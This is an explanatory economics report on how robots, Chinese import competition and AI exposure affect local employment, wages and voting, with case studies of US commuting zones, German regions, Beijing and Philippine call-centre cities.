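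These effects are relative to other areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add the gains that cheaper goods and higher profits bring to the whole country. They estimated a national loss of 0.2 percentage points in employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% in wages. The national job loss is about half what the regional comparison suggests, and even the local effect is about a quarter of the China shock's effect on the average zone.

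### Robots in German factory regions

In Germany, by contrast, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs fully offset the factory jobs that robots replaced. Their paper, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used the same kind of shift-share measure for German regions. An earlier version, *German Robots*, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, for a total of about 275,000 between 1994 and 2014, or 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment.

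Hardly any existing factory workers lost their jobs. They were more likely than other workers to stay with the same employer, often doing different tasks. The factories shrank because they hired fewer young people. In a 2018 presentation, *Adjusting to Robots*, the economists pointed to retraining within firms and the legal cost of dismissing staff. Job security came with lower pay, mostly for medium-skilled machine operators, while managers earned more. Dauth and colleagues found that robots raised output per worker but not average wages.

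American factories exposed to Chinese imports shrank mainly because young people stopped taking jobs in them. A region's total employment may not reflect this kind of harm. If a school leaver takes a job in a warehouse store instead of a car plant, regional employment doesn't change, but that person may earn less for decades.

It is less clear why service jobs grew in exposed German regions but shrank in exposed American ones. One possible reason is that German plants kept their staff, who went on spending in local shops.

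### AI in the years before ChatGPT

AI use is harder to measure than robot use. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used a Census Bureau survey that asked firms in 2021 whether they used any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Huang calculated the share of firms using them in each of 47 industries, then weighted these shares by each commuting zone's 2010 job mix to estimate the zone's exposure to AI. To separate the spread of AI from American booms and slumps, Huang predicted this exposure from AI use in the same industries in the European Union and from each zone's job mix in 1990, before most firms had much information technology.

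Between 2010 and 2021, the employment-to-population ratio fell 0.98 percentage points more, and wages fell 2.3% more, in zones with one standard deviation more exposure. The results hold when Huang ends the period in 2019, before the pandemic, or excludes the most exposed 1% of zones, in case Silicon Valley was driving trends in Europe too. Exposure did not predict how zones had fared between 1980 and 2010.

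The losses fell mostly on manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers, and more on men than on women. Other people and places score highest on the exposure maps. The technologies Huang studied probably explain part of the difference, since guided vehicles and machine vision are often used in warehouses and on production lines. Language models that write code and reports came later, so Huang's estimates are weak evidence about their effects.

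Huang then built a model of the whole economy that reproduces these regional losses exactly but still allows for a national gain. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27%, one more firm in every thousand adopting it raises the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1%. This is because cheaper production raises incomes everywhere, a gain that regional comparisons miss. If AI saves less than that, fewer people gain from lower prices while the same workers lose their tasks, and the same increase in adoption can lower the national employment ratio by as much as 0.20 percentage points and wages by as much as 0.8%.

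The size of these national effects is hard to take literally. If adoption rose by ten percentage points, a hundred times the increase behind these estimates, the more optimistic case would imply an implausible 14-point rise in the employment-to-population ratio. The model is more useful for showing that even the direction of the national effect depends on how much money AI saves, which regional data do not show.

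Using data for 2000 to 2020, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025) also found in *Artificial intelligence and jobs* that more exposed commuting zones lost employment. According to *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the study, AI lowered the average area's employment rate by 0.6 points compared with a world without AI. The losses came more through services than manufacturing. Low-skill and production workers did worst, while employment rose among the best paid and in science and technology occupations.

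Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured AI by the growth of jobs in 19 AI-related professions. Huang objects that these are essentially all of the computer and mathematical occupations except actuaries, and that firms may not use AI in the same places where people build it. For example, a hospital can buy software written in Seattle. The measure may also pick up the effects of ordinary software, although Bonfiglioli and colleagues report that AI's effect differs from that of other technologies.

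### Exposed industries that grew

Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared the same industry in different states and found that where its exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by one of the two published by the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of oil and gas, which is more exposed in Texas than in Oklahoma because it employs more coders and marketers there. According to the essay, AI made workers more productive, customers bought more at the lower cost, and firms hired more people to meet the demand.

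| Study | What counts as exposure | What it compares | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Robots per thousand workers | US commuting zones | −0.39 points per extra robot |
| Dauth and colleagues | Robots in local industries | German regions | About zero in total |
| Huang | Share of firms using AI | US commuting zones | −0.98 points per standard deviation |
| Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Growth in AI-related professions | US commuting zones | −0.6 points in the average zone |
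| Johnston and Makridis | Work that AI could do or speed up | Same industry in different states | +4% per standard deviation |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different technologies. Johnston and Makridis study the effects of generative AI, which Huang's data barely cover. A chatbot that helps a marketer write faster may create work, whereas a guided vehicle replaced a forklift driver.

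Huang also counts all jobs in a commuting zone, including those at a café that closes when an office shrinks, while Johnston and Makridis compare the same industry across states, so their comparison of the oil industry in two states includes only oil workers. Huang measures jobs per resident, whereas Johnston and Makridis measure the number of jobs. When a region adds jobs but its population grows faster, as happened after 2010 in zones exposed to Chinese imports, Huang's measure falls and theirs rises.

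The 4% estimate is also a relative effect. Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs in each of two states, and firms in the more exposed state use AI to win customers from the other. If 2,000 jobs move with the customers, the exposed state ends up with about 4% more jobs than the other, but national employment is unchanged. The method also assumes that, without AI, an industry would have grown as fast in states where it employs many coders as in states where it employs few.

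### Young workers in exposed jobs

National data are more current than any regional study. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, a payroll company. Its August 2026 update shows that between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

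They find no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall, and experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those in other jobs. As in the German car plants, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. Pay hardly adjusted.

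ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and it also shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI at successive stages of the technology, from before chatbots to today's agents. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure, while total employment in the same occupations did not fall.

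Most of that decline was in office and customer service jobs held by people without a degree, and little of it was among programmers. Clerks and customer service staff work almost everywhere, while programmers cluster in a few cities. If the finding is right, the young people affected are as likely to live in a state capital like Springfield as in San Jose.

Fewer openings for young people have little effect on unemployment figures. Atkinson and Yamco show in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) that fewer young people are moving directly from outside the workforce into exposed jobs. A computer science graduate who never finds a programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. Among 20- to 24-year-olds, the share in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September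 2025. That age group is about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone affected had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only about 0.1 points.

### Unemployment claims in the San Francisco Bay Area

California is the first state to track layoffs by AI exposure. People who claim unemployment insurance there choose their last occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), produced in partnership with the state's Employment Development Department, matches these occupations to AI exposure scores.

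Researchers found no surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed workers in California up to May 2026. The most exposed group of occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which updates the figures monthly, shows that claims from highly exposed occupations fell 1.3% in October 2026, to about 49,800.

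The Bay Area is an exception. Claims there from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Among Californians with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from exposed jobs went from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the first jump. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, when technology companies were cutting workers they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues attribute the 2023 rise mostly to such causes, but think these causes explain less well why claims were still high three years later.

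A test of whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs used six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from these firms ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped in the week they happened, mostly among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. About 58% of affected workers filed within ten weeks. Claims therefore register large layoffs in exposed jobs, but they would look the same if an employer blamed AI for layoffs caused by falling sales.

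The tracker counts people who lose a job and then file for unemployment benefits. It leaves out young people who were never hired, freelancers, and workers who find another job quickly. EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), the state's page on the tracker, warns against treating the counts as evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

Other highly educated metropolitan areas would be the next places to look, because unemployment has risen among graduates. According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, recent graduates used to be less likely than other workers to be unemployed and are now about a third more likely. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates rose by about half a point in more exposed occupations, even as graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs there. Even if unemployment rose by half a point among all graduates, the overall rate would rise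 by only 0.25 points in a city where half the workers have degrees and 0.1 points in a city where a fifth do. That 0.15-point gap would be easy to miss among normal changes in a city's unemployment rate.

Job postings could show a fall in hiring sooner than employment data. Indeed Hiring Lab found somewhat fewer postings in highly exposed metros, but *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign that AI had reduced postings for exposed occupations nationally.

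### Advertised wages in Beijing

The most detailed local study, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used five language models to rate the AI exposure of tasks in 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Exposure was highest in Beijing's central technology and finance districts.

He and colleagues then compared how advertised wages changed after ChatGPT's release in neighbourhoods with different levels of AI exposure in 2018. Advertised wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure, or about 14% after controlling for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump. The estimated drop was about 17.5% in 2023, but it was smaller in 2024 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers in the more exposed neighbourhoods still advertised more highly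 skilled jobs, so the researchers suggest that AI made skilled work easier while graduates kept arriving to compete for it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the technology crackdown began in the same districts that year. When He and colleagues tried a shift-share method, the estimate was almost three times as large and failed their test for similar earlier trends. Advertised wages also differ from what workers earn, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay in the United States.

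A neighbourhood is also a poor proxy for a local labour market. People commute across Beijing, so a wage cut in the finance district reduces incomes wherever its staff live. The study shows where the affected jobs are, which may be far from the households that lost income.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

In 2022, interest rates rose sharply, technology companies stopped hiring after a boom, and more firms settled into remote work. Each of these changes could have reduced hiring of young office workers in the same cities, apart from any effect of AI.

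Interest rates explain some of the decline but probably not most of it. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and it remains after they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Tucker found a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

Over-hiring is a more plausible explanation for job losses in the Bay Area than in the country as a whole. The gap for young workers persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI-exposed occupations had also returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

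Remote work is harder to separate from AI because both affect desk workers. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners who would have no colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler found that most of AI's apparent effect on young hires disappears once they account for firms' use of remote work. The Foundation for American Innovation essay responds that they measured remote work precisely for each firm, but measured AI only by a rough score for each occupation. When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the better-measured one. Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with survey questions about telework. Accounting for the change in remote work made almost no difference, but also accounting for its level removed up to half of the decline among young workers.

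A weak job market may be enough to explain the recent job losses among young workers in industries exposed to AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before large language models existed. Young workers in exposed industries had employment losses of 15 to 18% in those recessions, compared with 16% recently. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas their employment seems to have held up recently.

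Studies that compare firms using AI with other firms have so far produced conflicting results. A study of 285,000 American firms found that those adopting generative AI hired fewer junior workers while senior employment kept growing. In Denmark, the decline in employment among young workers was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

### How large an effect the data could miss

Most studies that compare exposed with unexposed occupations find no clear fall in total employment. This is reassuring only if they would have detected one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked what these studies can exclude. They start from

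percentage fall in employment ≈ q × percentage of working hours spent using AI

Surveys suggest that workers save about 0.36 hours for every hour they spend using AI. If employers cut staff in proportion to the hours saved, employment would fall by about 3.6% in an occupation whose workers use AI for 10% of their time.

Meng and Chen re-estimated two published comparisons using government survey data. The results were consistent with a q of up to 0.39 in one and 0.45 in the other, and neither can rule out that employers turned all of the time saved into job losses. The calculation assumes that every occupation responds the same way and that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

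American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. If each percentage point of hours spent using AI reduced employment by 0.39%, the top of that range would mean that employment was about 2.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. With 151 million jobs, that is a loss of 3.7 million, more than the 2 million that Chinese imports may have eliminated. This is the upper limit of this comparison, and the true loss could be zero.

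Even a national employment loss of 2.5% would be hard to detect by comparing regions. San Jose has about 1.2 times the AI exposure of the average metropolitan area, so its loss would be about 3%, only half a percentage point more than the average.

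## Call-centre cities in the Philippines

In the Philippines, much of the work most exposed to AI is in one industry, outsourced customer service, which is concentrated in a few cities. If AI displaces workers there, the damage should be easier to see than in American cities.

### An export industry in a few cities

Outsourcing firms in the Philippines answer calls and messages, keep accounts and process records, mostly for companies abroad. The firms employed 1.89 million people in 2025 and earned $40.3 billion, according to *Industry Overview* (IBPAP, 2026), from the industry's trade body. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that about 1.68 million of those jobs are in contact centres and related services.

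IBPAP puts the industry's revenue at about 8% of GDP, according to the Inquirer's *IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025*. The industry's share of output is smaller, because GDP counts only the value an industry adds to what it buys. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) note that the revenue is nearly as large as remittances from Filipinos abroad. North America accounts for 70% of the market.

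The Philippine Statistics Authority counted 849,058 workers in the industry in 2021, while IBPAP's figures for that year imply about 1.45 million. The two may define the industry differently. The official survey found average compensation of about 440,000 pesos a year, or roughly 1,700 pesos per working day. Only a fifth of Filipino employees had basic pay above 700 pesos a day in late 2022. The 1,700-peso figure includes benefits and the salaries of managers and engineers, but call-centre work probably still pays better than most other local jobs, as the cod fishery did in Newfoundland.

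Most of the jobs are in Metro Manila, but the share elsewhere is growing. Manila Bulletin's *Provinces now account for 30% of BPO jobs* (2022) puts the share outside the capital at 24% in 2016 and 29% in 2021, and lists Bacolod, Cebu, Clark, Davao and Iloilo as the locations most in demand. SunStar's *Cebu solidifies lead in IT-BPM boom* reports that the share has since reached 34%, or about 640,000 jobs. Ellspermann (2026), an executive at an outsourcing firm, estimates in *The New Playbook for Philippine BPO Sourcing* that Cebu has 160,000 of them. Firms have moved out because Metro Manila is expensive and they compete there for the same staff.

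### What AI does in a call centre

Paul Catacutan Aquino works in Davao, answering emails and chats about billing, subscriptions and technical faults. AI drafts replies, summarises information and suggests solutions. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that Aquino welcomes the help but says that some customers' problems still need a person and that the AI's answers are sometimes wrong. Some employers also use AI to grade agents' work, which a workers' group says puts more pressure on agents.

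People still handle unusual complaints, check the AI's answers and take responsibility for solving the problem. The boundary between human and AI work has already moved, though. Cucio and Hennig recall that before the pandemic the industry seemed fairly safe because AI could not show empathy, solve problems or hold a conversation in English.

How many agents a call centre needs depends on how many contacts AI settles alone and how much it speeds up the rest:

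agents needed = (1 − a) / (1 + p)

To handle the same volume of work, a call centre needs (1 − a)/(1 + p) of its original staff, where a is the share of contacts that AI settles without a person and p is the proportional increase in contacts an agent handles per hour. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of issues that support workers resolved per hour by 15%. If p is 0.15 and a is zero, the call centre needs 87% of its staff. If AI also settled a hypothetical 30% of contacts alone, it would need 61%.

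The second result is probably too low, because AI would handle the easiest contacts first. If those contacts take half as long as the others, removing them saves only 18% of agents' time, and the call centre needs 72% of its staff. The volume of work would then have to grow by about 40% to keep everyone employed. Punongbayan argues that cheaper service could bring in new clients and more work from existing ones, but that demand might rise only slightly.

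### Estimates of exposure

Cucio and Hennig combined occupational exposure scores with a Philippine survey covering about 80,000 workers. They called an occupation highly exposed if its score was above the median, then used features such as responsibility and physical working conditions to rate whether AI was more likely to help workers than replace them. By these measures, 36% of Filipino workers are highly exposed, and 14% of all workers are in highly exposed jobs where AI is more likely to replace them. Outsourcing has the highest proportion of such jobs of any industry, because 73% of its workers are contact-centre clerks.

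The scores assume that a clerk in Cebu does the same tasks as one in Ohio. Cucio and Hennig cite evidence that some jobs in developing countries involve more routine work, so their estimates may be too low.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, found lower exposure. It estimates that 27.2% of jobs, or 12.7 million, are exposed to generative AI, compared with 21 to 22% in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). Only 3.6% of jobs, or about 1.7 million, are in the most exposed category. Contact centres have roughly as many jobs, but they may not be the same ones. About 40% of women's jobs are exposed, twice the share for men.

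Around two in five jobs in Metro Manila are exposed to AI, and more than 30% in the two neighbouring regions. These averages can hide the exposure of smaller call-centre cities. The region around Bacolod, for example, has many farms, so its average is a poor guide to exposure in the city.

In 2017 an ILO study put 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers at high risk of automation. The industry employed about 1.1 million people in 2016, according to IBPAP, and its workforce has grown by about two thirds since.

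### Jobs and forecasts so far

The IT-BPM industry added about 80,000 jobs in 2025, a rise of about 4%, and has added 450,000 since 2022, according to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*. Firms are still opening sites in the provinces. Newsbytes.PH's *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites* (2026) reports that one Canadian firm plans 725 jobs outside Metro Manila. The ILO's *AI may affect nearly 80 million workers in the ASEAN region* finds no large-scale job losses from AI anywhere in Southeast Asia.

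Some of this growth came from the Philippines increasing its share of the world's outsourcing jobs from 15% in 2022 to 17% in 2025. If its share had stayed at 15%, the industry would have had about 220,000 fewer workers in 2025. Headcount can therefore grow for a while even if AI reduces the amount of work companies outsource worldwide. As Punongbayan notes, hiring might also have been stronger without AI.

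The employment totals may conceal some displacement. In a study by the Philippine labour department, 6% of surveyed firms reported cutting staff because of AI, according to PIDS, a government research institute. The workers' group BIEN Pilipinas told Guanzon that some outsourcing firms have put people on "floating status" after bringing in AI. These workers stay on the payroll without work or pay, so a headcount could still include them.

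In a University of the Philippines study covering 2019 to 2024, Macarasig (2026) found that occupations more exposed to AI had slower real wage growth but no clear difference in employment. Among occupations where AI does little to complement the worker, which is how Cucio and Hennig classify contact-centre clerks, greater exposure was associated with slower employment growth and a higher risk of unemployment. These findings compare occupations with one another, and the period includes the pandemic.

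In July 2026 IBPAP lowered its targets for 2028. The table gives the figures from BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) and adds revenue per worker.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2026 forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2027 forecast | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million | $22,800 |
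| 2028, slow growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, fast growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target from 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in all three forecasts, including the plan that IBPAP drew up before ChatGPT came out. IBPAP has cut the amount of business it expects but has not raised expected revenue per worker. This could still be consistent with a large effect from AI if clients demand lower prices as each agent handles more contacts. If prices hold up, AI could let the industry earn the same revenue with fewer workers than any of the forecasts assume.

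IBPAP attributes the cut only partly to AI. It also cites slower decisions by clients and competition from countries such as Colombia, Egypt and South Africa. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said in July that firms had not yet adopted AI at scale and had found other work for the entry-level staff affected by trials.

A bipartisan bill in the United States and proposals from the country's communications regulator would discourage companies from using call centres abroad. If Philippine employment fell in 2027, it would therefore be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to AI.

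### When a provincial call centre closes

Suppose a call centre with 2,000 workers closes in a provincial city. If each worker took home 300,000 pesos a year and spent half of it locally, the city's businesses would lose 300 million pesos in annual sales. If each job in those businesses depends on 200,000 pesos of sales, another 1,500 jobs would go. At the American estimate of about one extra job for each original job, the city would lose 2,000 further jobs instead. Gita-Carlos (2023) reports a much higher forecast from a council of business leaders that advises the Philippine president, in which 2.5 million outsourcing jobs would support 6.3 million others in food, transport, shops and property. At that rate the city would lose about 5,000 further jobs, but the council was making the case for the industry, and some of the jobs it counted would be elsewhere in the country.

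Most clients are American, so many agents work at night. Food stalls and drivers serving the night shift would lose most of their customers, even if other shops lost only some.

An office building vacated by a call centre could stand empty for a long time. Outsourcing firms account for about half of the demand for leased office space in the Philippines, according to the investment adviser Move to Asia, and the share may be higher in a city with few other large employers. If one firm left because of its own problems, another might take over the offices and hire some of the staff. But if AI were reducing the need for agents everywhere, the likely tenants would be giving up space too. Landlords who rent rooms to agents would also lose income, though lower rents would help the people who stayed.

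### Work abroad

Filipinos who move for work often go abroad. Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026) describes economists' concern that AI threatens clerical work while skilled workers keep leaving the country for better opportunities. The article discusses workers in general, so it is weak evidence of what laid-off call-centre agents would do.

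In the formula from Borusyak and colleagues, people leave when the shock at home is worse than in the places they would go to. Agents from Bacolod would gain little by moving to Manila or Cebu, where the same industry would be cutting jobs. Office jobs abroad are exposed too, so the best prospects would be in work done in person, such as caring for the elderly, which an agent may not be trained for or want to do. Unlike a machinist moving from Massachusetts to Arizona, a Filipino worker going abroad also needs a visa and usually a job offer. A host country can withdraw permission to stay, as foreign garment workers on Saipan found when their factories closed.

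Work abroad helps the city left behind in one way, because migrants send money home. If an agent who took home 25,000 pesos a month and spent half of it locally moves abroad and sends back 15,000, and the family also spends half of that locally, the city's shops keep 60% of the household's spending. An American factory town usually loses all the spending of a household that moves away. Remittances do not fill the empty offices, however, and families are separated for years.

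### Retraining and income support

Agents who stay have little to live on while they look for work. A 2018 law introduced an unemployment benefit that pays half a worker's insured salary for at most two months. Workers on floating status still have an employer, so they probably cannot claim it. Newfoundland's fishery workers received income support for years. The ILO recommends income support for workers affected by AI and separate strategies for different regions.

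The government and industry have put more effort into training. IBPAP (2026) lists a scheme with the Technical Education and Skills Development Authority (the state skills agency), an AI academy in Cebu, and a programme with the education department. The courses are free to employees, so they mainly help people who still have a job. Madrid says the industry spends about $1.4 billion a year on training, or roughly $740 per worker.

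Retraining has so far taken place in a growing industry. A firm that is adding staff can move an agent from routine chats to insurance claims, but a shrinking firm can't do that for everyone. Punongbayan asks what workers are supposed to train for, and wants the government to judge courses by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more. The industry hopes to grow in financial analysis, healthcare administration and complex customer support. AI is also improving at that work, and if it takes over the simple customer contacts that recruits learn from, fewer people will gain the experience needed for the harder jobs. Punongbayan therefore proposes paid apprenticeships.

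BIEN Pilipinas says that training has brought its members higher targets but not higher pay. In October 2026 it lobbied for a bill against floating status, and it supports a proposed inquiry into how outsourcing firms introduce AI and how much say workers have. IBPAP has joined with banks, property developers and others to find investors outside the US, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026). This would make the industry less dependent on American politics, but the new investors can also use AI.

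## How the China shock changed votes and policy

The best evidence on how concentrated job losses change politics comes from factory regions in the United States and Western Europe. Voters in regions that faced more competition from Chinese imports moved towards right-wing parties. A typical difference in exposure between regions shifted the vote by two percentage points or less, which was enough to matter in close elections.

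### American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, used the same shift-share measure and much the same instrument as the studies of jobs. Congressional district lines cut across commuting zones, so the researchers divided counties along district lines and gave each part the exposure of its commuting zone. States also redraw their districts every ten years, so the researchers left out most comparisons between elections before and after the new maps took effect in 2012. For presidential elections, they compared counties in 2000, 2008 and 2016, when a president was finishing a second term and no incumbent was running.

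Between 2000 and 2008, the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote fell 3.5 points in the average county. The change was about 0.9 points more favorable to Republicans in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese import competition than in one at the 25th, which mostly means that exposed counties swung against the party less. By 2016 the gap was about 1 point.

The effect on who sat in Congress was larger. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose about 13 percentage points more in a more exposed district than in a less exposed one, mainly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Yet Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote barely changed, and in some years it fell. They gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained votes in safe districts.

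In counties where non-Hispanic White people were a minority, exposure instead raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points, again at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false positive. Most of their main estimates are also only marginally significant, and they call the evidence "strong though not definitive".

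Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi calculate that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. The calculation changes only the local vote, although the shock had already changed who sat in Congress before 2016. It also treats a difference between more and less exposed counties as a national effect.

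According to Autor and colleagues, James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that import competition in a district also made its member of Congress more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills. The increase was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones.

### Western Europe and Brexit

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 76 general elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured how much Chinese imports per worker grew in each region over the two years before an election, based on the region's initial mix of industries. They compared regions voting in the same election, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument for import growth.

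A region at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports had about €50 more of new imports per worker than one at the 25th. Colantone and Stanig estimate that this difference raised the vote for radical-right parties, such as France's National Front and the Austrian Freedom Party, by about 0.7 points, when their average vote was 5%. The estimate ranged from about 0.5 to 1 point when they allowed for different trends in regions with, for example, more service jobs or more foreign-born residents. Without the instrument it is only 0.2 points, which they think is too low because booms raise both imports and support for mainstream parties.

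VoxEU's *Globalisation and Brexit* reports a similar pattern in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for Leave was about 2 percentage points higher in regions with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. Within Wales, the estimates imply that support for Leave would be 4.5 points higher in the Gwent Valleys, a heavily exposed former industrial area, than in Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan. The actual gap was 16 points, so most of it had other causes.

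### Robots

Industrial robots, like Chinese imports, have moved votes to the right. In a 2021 study, Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig estimated how vulnerable individual Europeans were to robots, based on their personal characteristics and where they lived. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, report that more vulnerable people were more likely to be in economic distress and to support the radical right. Several other studies, some of individuals and some of regions, reach similar conclusions.

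Many of the parties that gained votes because of automation promised protection from foreign competition, which does not prevent automation. Colantone and colleagues argue that neither researchers nor voters can easily tell what caused a region's decline, and they cite survey evidence that people see trade barriers as a remedy even for job losses that trade did not cause. A party can therefore win votes by promising trade barriers where automation caused the decline.

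Simple maps of automation and voting are much weaker evidence. Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide*, written after the 2018 midterm elections, found that Democrats represented only 4 of the 50 congressional districts most exposed to automation and all 50 of the least exposed. But those districts also differed in schooling and many other ways, and Brookings cites the economist Jed Kolko's view that these influences are nearly impossible to separate fully.

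### Race, education and religion

Trade studies try to separate these influences by comparing otherwise similar places, but their results depend on how they define similar. When Autor and colleagues compared counties with similar mixes of industries and occupations, they estimated that one extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration raised the Republican presidential vote share by about 4 points between 2000 and 2016. When they also allowed each of the nine census divisions its own trend, the estimate fell to 1.7 points. More than half of the original estimate therefore came from exposed counties being in regions that were moving towards the Republicans anyway.

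Controlling for a county's age structure, racial make-up and share of graduates changed the estimate little, which suggests that trade exposure is not just a stand-in for race or education. The controls do not include religion. If devout voters were moving to the Republicans faster than others, and exposed counties had more of them than neighbouring counties, the estimated effect of trade would include part of that shift.

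Yi Che and colleagues found that exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues reply that the study covers an earlier period and mixes elections with and without an incumbent.

The political scientist Diana Mutz has argued that the 2016 vote reflected a fear of losing status rather than economic hardship. Colantone and colleagues see the two explanations as complementary, because economic shocks can change cultural attitudes. They use the medical term "comorbidity" to describe a backlash in which trade, automation, immigration, budget cuts and culture reinforce one another. Autor and colleagues say it would be wrong to treat the China shock as the fundamental cause of the gap between the parties in Congress, which had been widening since the late 1970s, long before the shock.

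### How local decline changes votes

The simplest explanation is that people who lose income vote against whoever is in power. The robot study partly supports this, since more vulnerable individuals were more often in distress. But Colantone and Stanig found in survey data on individual voters that Chinese imports affected the votes of service workers and public employees about as much as those of other people, even though imports did not compete with service or public jobs. They conclude that voters respond to what happens to their region as well as to themselves. In the United States, the Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese Trade Competition Increase Nativism and Elect Trump?* describes research by James Bisbee, who found that people living near businesses hit by Chinese competition became more negative about trade, immigration and American leadership in the world.

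This is good evidence that the reaction spread beyond factory workers, but it doesn't rule out personal losses as a cause, because the factory closures also hurt local businesses, public services and house values.

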